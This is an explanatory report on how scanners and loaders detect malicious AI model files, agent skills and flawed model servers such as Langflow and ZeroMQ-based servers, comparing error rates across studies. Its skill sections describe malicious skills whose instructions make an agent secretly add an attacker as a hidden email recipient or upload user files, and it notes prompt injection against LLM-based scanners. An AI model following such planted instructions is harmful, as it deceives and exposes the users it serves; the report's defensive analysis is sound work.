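Most people who use these scanners will encounter false alarms far more often than the missed attacks described in the advisories. Qin and colleagues first tested the scanners on popular Hugging Face files that they had inspected by hand and found harmless. PickleScan flagged 177 (25.4%) of the 697 files it could scan.

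Most of these files had no valid scan result on Hugging Face, so they weren't a random sample of the site. The researchers added 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". All 21 were harmless, but all three scanners flagged them.

Most of the 21 were versions of YOLO, a family of object-detection models. These files use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, to rebuild part of the model. For example, `getattr(detector, "forward")` fetches the function that runs the detector. There is good reason to include `getattr` in a scanner's list, because an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. But the name `getattr` alone doesn't show which part the file is fetching.

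Among the repositories studied, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month, Hugging Face's "unsafe" label was no evidence of malice. The label could be much more accurate for obscure uploads, since a malicious model may not stay online long enough to become popular.

PickleScan's false-positive rate also depends on which ratings count as warnings. Of the 8,859 popular files with a Hugging Face result, 34% were labelled "caution" and only 0.2% "unsafe". Qin and colleagues seem to have counted PickleScan's suspicious rating as a detection, because they credit it with catching two attacks in which it flagged an unknown import. JFrog counted the same rating as a miss. A company that acts only on names listed as dangerous will have a false-positive rate far below 25.4%, but it loses protection against functions missing from the list.

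### DITTO: judging how a file uses a function

To reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that examines what a file does with each function it imports.

DITTO starts the model's normal loader, such as PyTorch's, lets it unpack the file, and intercepts the pickle just before the loader would run it. The scanner therefore reads the same bytes that the loader would have run, which avoids the disagreements over extensions and archives.

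It then simulates the stack machine. DITTO runs routine instructions normally, but instead of carrying out sensitive imports, calls or changes to objects, it puts a placeholder on the stack and records where the placeholder came from. It also records any later use of the placeholder. In the square-root example, if `sqrt` wasn't on DITTO's allowlist, the record would contain an import of `sqrt` followed by a call to it with the argument 16.

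DITTO takes its allowlist from PyTorch's weights-only loader and uses it only to decide which imports need closer examination, not to give a verdict.

A full record can be very long, so DITTO works backwards from each sensitive step and keeps only the steps that contributed to it. This reduces the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. In one malicious model, it reduced 258 steps to two: an import of `eval` and a call to it with a string of code.

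Finally, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default) classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious, based on the shortened record. It must also explain how the file uses each sensitive function, so that a person can check its reasoning.

The researchers compared DITTO with the other scanners on PickleBench, a set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below include only files that each scanner could read.

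| Scanner | Files scanned | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

PickleScan's false-negative rate, which looks as good as DITTO's, leaves out seven malicious files that PickleScan couldn't read. PickleScan would miss 7 of the 92 malicious files (7.6%) if a gate let unreadable files through, and none if the gate rejected them.

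PickleScan and DITTO differ most in their false alarms. Suppose a site receives 10,000 model files, ten of them malicious (an invented figure). At the rates in the table, PickleScan would flag all ten along with about 2,870 harmless files, and DITTO would flag all ten along with about 70. A person could realistically examine DITTO's 80 or so warnings, though only about one in eight would be correct.

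These results may be too favourable to DITTO, because the same researchers designed the scanner and assembled the benchmark. They made nine of the 92 malicious files themselves to demonstrate weaknesses in existing scanners, and they designed DITTO to address those weaknesses. Most of the others came from earlier studies, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well DITTO would detect attacks that people invent after reading how it works. Even if the 92 files were a random sample of all attacks, zero misses in so small a sample would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

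DITTO's accuracy also depends on the language model used as the judge. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those files only demonstrated an attack, for instance by running a command that printed a message, which is apparently why the model classified them as harmless. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors. A team that switches to a cheaper judge should therefore repeat the whole test.

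All 20 of DeepSeek's own mistakes over three runs were false alarms. In 13 cases, the record didn't contain enough information to establish that the file was harmless. In the other seven, the model described the file's behaviour as normal but still gave the verdict "likely malicious". A second check for contradictions between the explanation and the verdict might remove some of these.

Using a language model also exposes DITTO to prompt injection, which can't affect a plain list of names. In a preliminary test, Qin and colleagues placed a harmful command and a misleading comment among more than 800 harmless steps. DITTO still recognised the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. The shortened record doesn't depend on the language model, so a reviewer who doubts the verdict can still read what the file would have imported and called.

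## Scanners for agent skills

A scanner can search an agent skill's Python scripts for calls such as `eval` and `os.system` as it would any other code. But the agent also follows the skill's written instructions, so a skill can be dangerous even if it contains no dangerous function calls.

### Harm through scripts and through instructions

Every skill has a `SKILL.md` file, which contains the skill's purpose and instructions for carrying it out. When a task seems to match that purpose, the agent loads the instructions. It may also run the skill's scripts, usually with all of the user's privileges.

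For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two websites where people find and download them. They used pattern rules and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They then ran these in isolated containers containing fake passwords, reviewed the ones that behaved oddly, and confirmed 157 as malicious.

One skill, `math-calculator`, contained a script that connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker control of the user's machine. A scanner that analyses Python code has a fair chance of detecting such a script.

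The instructions in an email skill told the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient, without asking or telling the user. The function that sends the message looks normal because the skill is meant to send email.

A third skill used both methods. It was a copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that instructed the agent to run a "backup" script. The script uploaded the user's files to a stranger's server.

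Of the 632 weaknesses that Liu and colleagues labelled in the 157 skills, 84.2% were in `SKILL.md` and only 8.5% in scripts. Pattern rules can still be useful for `SKILL.md`, because it often contains commands for the agent to run. The most common weakness was downloading a program and running it, and a rule can match that command in a text file as easily as in a script. Attacks that manipulated the agent's instructions made up about a third of the total.

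### What hubs do with a new skill

ClawHub is the public hub for the AI agent OpenClaw. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe how it screened skills in May 2026. Three scanners examined each one:

- VirusTotal, which passes files to about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses
- ClawHub's own engine, which compares code and text with a set of rules
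- skillspector, from the chip company NVIDIA, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions

A language model then read the results, along with information about the skill's origin, and labelled the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills.sh uses three commercial scanning services, while skills.rest and skillsmp.com run no scanner. Liu and colleagues found all 157 malicious skills on the two hubs without a scanner.

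A clean result also covers only the version the hub scanned. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied skills and added code to steal credentials later.

Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published reports for about 85,000 skills and found that skillspector advised against installing 45.8% of them. Unless nearly half of those skills are dangerous, most of the warnings are wrong or concern problems much less serious than malice.

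### Six scanners on 1,477 skills

To measure the errors, Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. Researchers built most of the malicious skills for benchmarks, and 243 came from public hubs. The team left out hub skills that were merely careless or whose purpose was unclear, so the test doesn't measure how well the scanners detect poor programming.

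Four of the scanners can work from rules alone, without a language model. The table shows how often each one blocked a skill in that mode.

| Scanner, rules only | Developer | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's engine | OpenClaw | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner | Cisco | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skillspector | NVIDIA | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | Kurt Payne | 85.1% | 50.4% |

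The scanners that caught more malicious skills also blocked more harmless ones. Both skill-scanner and skillspector blocked malicious skills at about three times the rate of harmless ones. For skillscan-security the ratio was only 1.7, so its high recall comes largely from blocking many skills of both kinds.

The 85.1% recall is also a little high because it leaves out 53 skills, all of them malicious, on which skillscan-security failed to finish. If a hub let those through, the recall would be 80.0%.

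Skill-vetter, itself a skill, had the best overall result. It gives a coding agent a checklist for inspecting another skill's files and deciding whether that skill's permissions suit its purpose. With the language model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, it caught 94.6% of the malicious skills but blocked 30.8% of the harmless ones.

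Adding a language model to a rule-based scanner helped too, but the effect on false positives depended on whether the model could remove findings. In skill-scanner, the model can add findings but can't remove the rules' findings. With Qwen3.6, recall rose from 36.1% to 95.1% and the false-positive rate from 12.0% to 17.8%. In skillspector, a model reviews the findings and can discard them. With Qwen3.6, the false-positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0%, but recall reached only 68.7%.

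### Why scanners missed malicious skills

The four rule-only modes produced a total of 1,935 misses, counting a skill once for each scanner that missed it. Yang and colleagues traced 1,120 of these (58%) to gaps in the rules. For example, a weather skill added an attacker's key to the list of keys that permit remote login, and skill-scanner, unlike skillspector, had no rule for this.

Another 482 misses (25%) involved instructions in ordinary language. One skill, presented as a tool for analysing lost Bitcoin, included instructions for Mac users to install a supposedly necessary extra utility by visiting a web page, copying a script and pasting it into the terminal. The harmful commands were on the web page, so the skill's files contained nothing for a command rule to match.

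In 310 cases (16%), the scanner detected the harmful behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill. For instance, skillscan-security detected a skill uploading customer data, but reported it as undeclared network access with Medium severity. Raising the severity enough to block such skills would also block benign ones, because the same type of finding appeared in 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of benign skills.

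ClawHub's engine can return a verdict of "suspicious" or "malicious", and Yang and colleagues counted only "malicious" as blocking. That choice accounts for very little of the engine's low recall (7.4%), because the engine had reported the harmful behaviour at a lower grade in only ten of its 820 misses.

Language models failed differently. Across three models, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those cases it had identified the harmful behaviour but passed the skill anyway. The most common reason, in 92 cases, was that the folder contained no executable code to carry out the instructions. An agent can carry out written instructions without such code, so that reasoning would suit an ordinary Python package but not a skill.

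Yang and colleagues added a warning against this reasoning to skill-vetter's prompt, along with guidance on recognising legitimate behaviour. On 300 new skills from one of the benchmarks, GPT-5.4's average number of false alarms fell from 66 to 9, and its misses from 11 to 6.

The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with the 93.0% figure. On SkillSafetyBench, which wasn't part of the main test, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 missed an average of 109 of 154 malicious skills, a recall of about 29%. With the revised prompt, it missed an average of 114.

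### Why scanners blocked harmless skills

Yang and colleagues also examined 2,790 findings that had contributed to false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. For example, the skill `clawcall`, which makes phone calls for the user, sent its access key to the ClawCall service. That service had issued the key, so this was an ordinary login.

A further 19% concerned code that an outsider might be able to exploit, such as shell commands and database queries. An outsider could control the input in only about 1% of these. Most of the others used local input or fixed values, or were examples in documentation that the scanner had mistaken for running code.

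Some false alarms come from much simpler confusions. Liu and colleagues found that a code-injection rule in skill-scanner matched any call to a function named `compile`. Flagging Python's built-in `compile()` is reasonable because it turns text into code that a program can then run. But `re.compile()`, which many harmless scripts use, only prepares a search pattern. For example, `re.compile("[0-9]+")` prepares a search for numbers. Syntax-tree matching of the kind Bandit uses would tell the two functions apart.

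The scanner correctly detected that the `clawcall` skill was sending a key, so better matching wouldn't help. Determining whether that was dangerous also required identifying whose key it was and where it was going.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked a scanner for a related technology, MCP servers, which are programs that supply agents with tools. The scanner's precision was between 79% and 93% for problems with a narrow, recognisable form, such as a missing version number. Precision was between 17% and 24% where the danger depended on what the program later did with a value, such as whether a string reached a shell.

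### What happens when malicious skills are rare

In Yang and colleagues' test, 60% of the skills were malicious. The share on a real hub is far smaller, so the same scanner would have much lower precision there.

If the 157 skills confirmed by Liu and colleagues were the only malicious ones among their 98,380, and skill-scanner's rules performed as they did in the test, the rules would flag about 57 of the 157 (36.1%). They would also flag about 11,800 of the 98,223 harmless skills (12.0%). Precision would be about 0.5%, or 57 out of roughly 11,860 flagged skills.

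The same calculation for all five modes gives these results:

| Scanner | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's engine | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 57 | 11,800 | 0.5% |
| skillspector, rules only | 82 | 17,000 | 0.5% |
| skillscan-security | 134 | 49,500 | 0.3% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 146 | 6,200 | 2.3% |

The first row shows no false alarms among 591 harmless skills, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, which would mean some 500 false alerts on the hub. Even skill-vetter would raise about 43 false alerts for every correct one. For half of its alerts to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 6.3% to about 0.15%.

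Passing skill-scanner's rules would be weak evidence that a skill is safe. About 1 in 860 of the skills that passed would be malicious, compared with about 1 in 630 of all skills. Among skills that passed skill-vetter, about 1 in 8,400 would be malicious, if its recall really was 93.0%.

All of this depends on the count of malicious skills, which may be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 benign and the rest careless or unclear. Liu and colleagues point out that the hubs removed all 157, but a hub may well remove a reported skill just to be safe. With 95 malicious skills, skill-scanner's precision would be about 0.3%.

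However, Liu and colleagues' sandbox ran each skill for at most 60 seconds. They checked a sample of the suspicious skills they hadn't confirmed and reported that 93.2% contained triggers the sandbox hadn't set off. If all such skills were malicious, which seems unlikely, there would be about 4,000 of them and skill-scanner's precision would be about 11%, so almost nine in ten of its alerts would still be false.

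The error rates may not carry over to a hub either. On the 95 confirmed skills, skill-scanner's rules caught three, or 3.2%, compared with their overall recall of 36.1%. At 3.2% recall, about one alert in 4,000 would be correct. skillspector's rules caught 91 of the same 95. One publisher had produced 85 of the original 157 skills from a single template, so a scanner's score on this set may depend mostly on whether its rules match that template.

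The test seems a reasonable guide to how often skill-scanner raises false alarms in practice, but a poor one for skillspector. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran skill-scanner on two hubs, where it flagged 14.0% and 16.7% of skills, close to its 12.0% false-positive rate in the test. skillspector's false-positive rate in the test was between 7.0% and 22.2%, depending on the mode, but it advised against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub.

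Other tests of skill-scanner have given very different results. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues report that it caught 91% of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. They judged a skill by its number of alerts, whereas Yang and colleagues required at least one alert of High or Critical severity. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), the scanner caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of 13 harmless ones. A published recall for skill-scanner is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold and sample used.

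### How far scanners disagree

Three studies have compared scanners on tens of thousands of skills and found that different scanners seldom flag the same ones. Hubs that use several scanners therefore can't count on the results to confirm one another.

| Study | Skills compared | Scanners | Flagged by at least one | Flagged by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 | 5 | 8,402 (31.0%) | 33 (0.12%) |
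| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 3 | 35,600 (52.8%) | 468 (0.69%) |
| *After the Party* | 61,990 | 3 | 24,148 (39.0%) | 446 (0.72%) |

Holzbauer and colleagues used data from around March 2026, and all the skills in their comparison came from skills.sh. Koc and colleagues used a copy of ClawHub from the end of May. In their data, a single scanner accounted for 81.9% of the flagged skills, and any two scanners agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. The third study, *After the Party* (2026), also covers ClawHub.

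In the data from Holzbauer and colleagues, the share of skills that a scanner flagged also varied, from 3.8% for one service on skills.sh to 41.9% for a scanner on ClawHub. Part of that gap comes from differences between the hubs, but scanners disagreed widely within each hub too.

Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners look for different problems and a skill can easily have one without the other. VirusTotal mainly recognises known malware in files, while skillspector mainly reports skills that ask for broad powers or don't explain what they do. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and skillspector 6.8%. Of the 25,504 labelled suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 12.7% and skillspector 75.3%.

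Agreement between scanners can also change when a hub changes its checks. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software-engineering skills on ClawHub in late June, after the hub had updated its evaluation. VirusTotal and skillspector flagged the same 19.6% of these skills, while VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4% and skillspector alone another 17.3%. Koc and colleagues had found far less overlap a month earlier, though in a different selection of skills.

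Holzbauer and colleagues then tested whether flagged skills still looked suspicious in the context of their project. They took skills that both skill-scanner and a language model had flagged, and gave another model extracts from the surrounding GitHub repository. Only 15 of 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

This is good evidence that context can explain many alerts, but the 0.52% isn't a reliable estimate of how many flagged skills are malicious. A skill counted as malicious only if its repository looked suspicious, so a harmful skill in an otherwise legitimate project could be missed. The model was also given at most 100 lines from each of three code files. Two people checked 18 of the repositories by hand and considered all of them benign, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

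### Using alerts to order a review queue

Holzbauer and colleagues recommend treating scanner results as alerts that need interpretation, and Koc and colleagues argue against letting any single scanner decide whether to block a skill. A hub can instead use the results to decide which skills a person or a slower tool should examine first. A false alarm then takes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't keep an honest author's skill off the hub.

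In ClawHub's data, VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills (7.7%), including 150 of the 206 that the hub labelled malicious. A reviewer who started with VirusTotal's alerts would reach almost three quarters of the malicious skills after examining about one skill in 13. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the language model that assigned the labels had seen VirusTotal's results.

The scanner skillspector gives each skill a risk score, which averaged 59.3 for suspicious skills and 22.1 for clean ones. But it reported no issues for 192 of the 206 malicious skills, so a queue sorted by this score alone would put nearly all of them at the bottom.

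Even a well-ordered queue can be too long to review by hand. At a hypothetical ten minutes per alert, a reviewer would need almost 2,000 hours to check the 11,860 alerts from skill-scanner's rules. Hubs can shorten the queue by adding automatic stages before human review. *SkillSieve* (2026) tested this on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills. Rules that take little compute flagged all 55 malicious skills and 106 harmless ones. A language model then reduced the false alarms to 28 while still flagging every malicious skill, and a jury of several models reduced them to five, sending four disputed cases to a person.

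Those results are somewhat optimistic because the developers set the first-stage threshold using scores from the same 390 skills. The false-positive rate after the last stage was about 1.5%. On a hub with 98,000 harmless skills, that rate would produce about 1,500 false alarms, or roughly 250 hours of work at ten minutes each.

Running cheap rules before a small model may save little money, although that is the usual reason for running them first. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, checking all 98,380 skills with skill-vetter would cost about $114 using Qwen3.6 and about $50,000 using GPT-5.4. Judging by their test, GPT-5.4 would also produce almost five times as many false alarms.

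## Langflow and the ZeroMQ model servers: two kinds of flaw in running software

A model file or a skill does harm when somebody loads or installs it, but a server is at risk for as long as it runs, because it accepts messages from other machines. A flaw in how it handles those messages may let a stranger run code on it. Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, passed strangers' text to `exec`, which Bandit flags by name. The flaw in several model servers was less visible because they used a function in the messaging library ZeroMQ that unpickles whatever it receives, so the word "pickle" need not appear in the server's own code.

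### How Langflow's code check ran the code

Langflow is an open-source web application in which users build an agent by connecting boxes on a screen. Users can edit the Python code that controls each box. Langflow has an endpoint, an address where a server accepts a particular kind of request, to check edited code for mistakes.

Versions before 1.3.0 let anyone who could reach this endpoint over the network run code on the server without logging in, according to *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, NIST's entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Sunkavally (2025), who works for Horizon3, the security company that reported the flaw, explains the cause in *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

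The endpoint parsed the submitted text into a syntax tree and picked out the imports and function definitions. It tried each import to see whether the module existed. It then compiled each function definition and passed it to `exec`. That may have looked safe, because defining a function doesn't run the function's body. But Python does run some parts of a definition straight away, as in this harmless example:

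```python
from datetime import date

def report(day=date.today()):
    return f"Report for {day}"
```

Python calls `date.today()` when it runs the definition of `report`, to set the default value of `day`, even if nobody uses `report`. Anyone who could submit a definition to Langflow could therefore make the server evaluate an expression of their choice with the server's privileges.

Sunkavally noticed the `exec` call "within a few minutes" of opening the source code. Bandit would have flagged it too, but the developers wouldn't have learned much from the warning. Langflow exists to run its users' Python, which Sunkavally calls "remote code execution as a feature", and by design it had no sandbox. Bandit would also report the `exec` calls that work as the developers intended, with the same severity and confidence.

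This call was a vulnerability because strangers could reach it. NIST's entry lists the flaw under both code injection and missing authentication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses only the second class, listing the flaw as "Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability" in its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA added it on 5 May 2025, less than a month after a third party published a working attack.

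### A login that let everyone in

Langflow's developers merged a fix 11 days after Horizon3's first report and released it in version 1.3.0 on 31 March 2025. AhnLab's *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-3248)* gives the title of the change as "fix: auth current user on code validation". After the fix, the endpoint required a login but still passed function definitions to `exec`.

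Sunkavally pointed out that an ordinary user could still exploit the endpoint to gain administrator privileges. However, ordinary users could already run code on the server in other ways, so the exploit gave them little extra access. By that reasoning, the fix was adequate as long as the login kept out people without accounts.

On a Langflow server with default settings, the 2025 fix only added one step to the attack. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes a second endpoint, for automatic login, that gave an administrator's access token to anyone who requested one. An attacker could then use the token to submit code for checking. The token was valid for 365 days, according to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint*. The combined flaw affected versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0.

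Sunkavally wrote in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet had authentication turned on, which would have protected them from this combination. Attackers still used it. NIST's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* records that CISA added it to the catalogue on 4 August 2026 with a three-day deadline for action, compared with three weeks for the 2025 flaw.

Version 1.10.1 removed `exec` from the check. According to Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution*, the endpoint now only compiles each definition, which reveals syntax errors without running the code. The table shows what Bandit's `exec` rule would report about the check in each period.

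| Langflow version | What the check did with a definition | Who could use it to run code | Bandit's `exec` warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1.3.0 | Ran it | Anyone who could reach the server | Yes |
| 1.3.0 to 1.10.0 | Ran it | Any user, or anyone if automatic login was on | Yes |
| 1.10.1 and later | Compiled it only | Nobody, by this route | No |

Scans from before and after the 2025 fix would have shown no difference, although the fix mattered a great deal on servers with a working login. The skill-scanner rule that matches any function named `compile` is cruder and could get the last row wrong, because it would flag the repaired check.

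### Attacks through other routes

If a program runs code for anyone who is logged in, a flaw in its access controls can be as serious as a misplaced `exec`. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a flaw in Langflow's profile picture download. An outsider could use it to read any file the application could open, including the key that signs login tokens, and then use that key to forge a token. Between 19 and 31 August 2026, CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses send requests matching this attack. A list of dangerous functions is little help in finding such a flaw, because reading files, like deleting them, is common in ordinary code.

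Another flaw concerned flows, Langflow's name for the agents and workflows that users build. Owners can make a flow public, for instance as a demonstration. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* explains that a stranger could submit altered data for a public flow, and that Langflow passed part of it to `exec` while preparing the flow to run. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that attackers began looking for vulnerable servers about 20 hours after the advisory appeared in March 2026. The security company Sysdig observed this search and saw the first attacks an hour later. A team that installs updates weekly would probably still have been vulnerable.

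Attackers' interest in Langflow grew quickly in 2026. In September, SecurityWeek quoted the security company VulnCheck as saying it knew of only one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and of 11 more since. VulnCheck's *Pwning the AI Stack* counts more than 15,000 successful attacks on its decoy servers through three flaws, including the one from 2025. The figure is good evidence that attackers still look for old versions, but it doesn't measure how many real servers they took over, because these were decoys. One persistent attacker could also account for many of these attacks.

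KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) reports that IBM announced four more flaws on 28 October 2026. An attacker can exploit two of them without an account, and one of those two lets the attacker run any code on the server. The flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and only 1.13.0 fixes them.

### Langflow's own screening

Langflow also has an assistant that uses a language model to write new components. GCVE's *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC*, a copy of a Langflow advisory, argues that users could reasonably expect Langflow to validate this code statically. Instead, Langflow ran the code on the server during validation, repeating the mistake of its original code check in a newer part of the program.

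IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation, validation* adds that Langflow ran the code before the user had approved it. This could harm even an honest user, since the model might write harmful code and the user would have no chance to reject it before it ran.

The same bulletin lists flaws in two of Langflow's defences. One was a security scan that, like Bandit, examined the syntax tree of submitted Python, but an attacker with an account could get code past it. The other was an optional allowlist that let the server run only trusted components. Langflow recognised these components by a hash, a short value calculated from their code, but it compared only part of each hash, so an attacker could craft different code whose hash matched in that part. Version 1.11.0 fixed all of these flaws.

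A third defence, the import allowlist in Langflow's Python Interpreter component, failed because it checked only which modules code imported. By default, it allowed only `math`. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* (2026) explains that Python's built-in functions, including `eval` and `open`, remained available. Version 1.9.4 fixed this.

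IBM scores the flaws in the scan and the hash check at 8.8 out of 10. That seems too high for a server where every user may already run code, because bypassing the scan would gain them little. The score is more reasonable where an administrator has restricted custom code and relies on these checks to enforce the restriction.

### One receiving function in several model servers

A model server keeps a model in memory and uses it to answer requests. Large models often need several processes or machines that exchange messages, and many servers use ZeroMQ for this. Python programs use ZeroMQ through the PyZMQ library.

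PyZMQ has a convenience function that pickles and sends a Python object, and another, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it. PyZMQ's documentation warns that calling `recv_pyobj` means "explicitly trusting incoming messages with full arbitrary code execution". If a server calls it on a socket (a connection point for messages) that is open to strangers, any of them can send a pickle that runs a command on the server.

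Lumelsky's *ShadowMQ* (2025) describes how the security company Oligo found this in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for applications that use its Llama models. Meta fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-50050, in October 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) gives two assessments of its severity, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

Oligo then searched other model servers and found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Some of it was copied. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed from both.

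The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause of the others. Lumelsky's examples don't establish that, since they show copying from vLLM and SGLang but not from Meta. Some of the developers may have independently chosen the same convenient method.

The projects chose different remedies, which Lumelsky summarises as follows:

| Server | Date | Remedy | Does the server still unpickle messages? |
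|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | October 2024 | JSON in place of pickle | No |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A new engine as the default | Not with the new engine |
| TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | A signature check on each message | Yes, if the signature is valid |
| Max Server | June 2025 | msgpack, a compact data format, in place of pickle | No |

Replacing pickle is the most thorough remedy, but it takes some work because developers have to define what each message may contain. Llama Stack's *JSON serialization for parallel processing queue*, which moved its messages to JSON, added 158 lines and removed 52. vLLM's new engine also avoids pickle for these messages, using msgpack instead, according to hungchun0201's *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*. Although the new engine became the default, anyone who switched back to the old one could still have been vulnerable.

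NVIDIA's remedy keeps pickle and restricts who can send it. The sender calculates a code, called an HMAC, from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. This works well as long as the key stays secret and the check comes before the unpickling. (PyZMQ's documentation has an example of this method, but it misspells the name of a module that it imports, so it stops with an error until somebody corrects it.)

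In November 2025, Lumelsky reported that SGLang's fixes were incomplete and that Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research framework, was still vulnerable. Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet. That count is an upper limit on the number of servers at risk from this flaw, because many programs use ZeroMQ without pickle. Lumelsky describes demonstrations against TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but no real attacks, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than for Langflow.

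### What a rule for recv_pyobj would catch

Here is a short program that receives an object through ZeroMQ:

```python
import zmq

receiver = zmq.Context().socket(zmq.PULL)
receiver.connect("tcp://localhost:5555")
message = receiver.recv_pyobj()
```

A rule for `pickle.loads` finds nothing here, because the PyZMQ library makes the call. Bandit's pickle rule would also miss it in the library code that Lumelsky reproduces, where `recv_pyobj` passes `pickle.loads` as an argument to another function instead of calling it directly.

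The obvious response is to add `recv_pyobj` to the list, as a contributor to Bandit once proposed for `pandas.read_pickle`. The method is called on a socket object, and the programmer chooses the name of the variable that holds it, in this case `receiver`. Bandit doesn't work out what kind of object a variable holds, so an entry for `zmq.Socket.recv_pyobj` would miss the call. A wildcard entry, `*.recv_pyobj`, would find it and would probably cause few accidental matches, since the name is so unusual.

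Other functions are harder to add. Semgrep has a rule for a similar function, `recv` in Python's multiprocessing module, but ordinary network sockets also have a `recv` function, which returns plain bytes. The rule therefore looks for a variable set to a multiprocessing connection, followed by a call to `recv` on that variable. Semgrep gives the rule Low confidence.

Somebody would have to describe `recv_pyobj` to CodeQL as both a source and a sink, because the function receives the untrusted data and unpickles it in a single call.

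If the scanners had added such a rule in October 2024, when Meta fixed Llama Stack, it would have been available seven months before the disclosures about vLLM and TensorRT-LLM, and eight months before Max Server's fix. It would have flagged every copy that still contained the call by name, and people who copy code usually keep the function names. Lumelsky adds that coding assistants tend to repeat common examples, safe or not, and the rule would also catch the call in code they generate.

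A rule added after an incident can be very useful for catching the same mistake again, but not for catching the next library function that does the same thing under another name.

A reviewer would also have to sort the results, because the rule would flag a server whose processes exchange messages only within one protected machine, where `recv_pyobj` may be acceptable. Some warnings would also remain after a fix. Bandit still gives its pickle warning for a server that verifies a signature before calling `pickle.loads`, just as the `exec` warning remained on Langflow's check after the developers required a login for it.

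A new rule would not have helped Langflow, because `exec` was already on the list. Its developers added a test instead. According to Resecurity, the test submits a function definition to the code check and confirms that Python doesn't evaluate the default argument. Because it examines what the program does, it would fail if a later change made Python evaluate the argument again, even through a function that no scanner lists. But the test protects only that check, and IBM's October bulletin includes yet another flaw in the assistant. An attacker with an account could get the assistant to write and submit a component containing operating-system commands.

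## PyTorch's weights-only loader and PickleBall: allowing only named functions

Llama Stack and Max Server became safer when their developers stopped using pickle for messages. Pickle is harder to replace as a format for AI models, because people still download many old pickled files. A restricted loader is a compromise that reads pickles but lets a file use only the functions and classes on an allowlist.

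A scanner such as PickleScan reports whether a file looks dangerous, and the user or the hub decides what to do. A restricted loader checks each function just before using it and stops with an error if the function isn't on the allowed list. Because the same program checks and loads the file, this rules out the disagreements between scanner and loader that let some malicious files past PickleScan.

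However, a restricted loader also refuses harmless files that need an unlisted function. It protects only the people whose programs use it, whereas Hugging Face can scan a file once for everyone who downloads it.

### How the weights-only loader works

PyTorch's developers recommend saving a model as a state dict, a table that pairs the name of each part of the model with its numbers, stored in arrays called tensors. Rebuilding the table takes only a few functions, so the developers could list them and refuse everything else. A programmer turns on this restriction with `torch.load("model.pt", weights_only=True)`.

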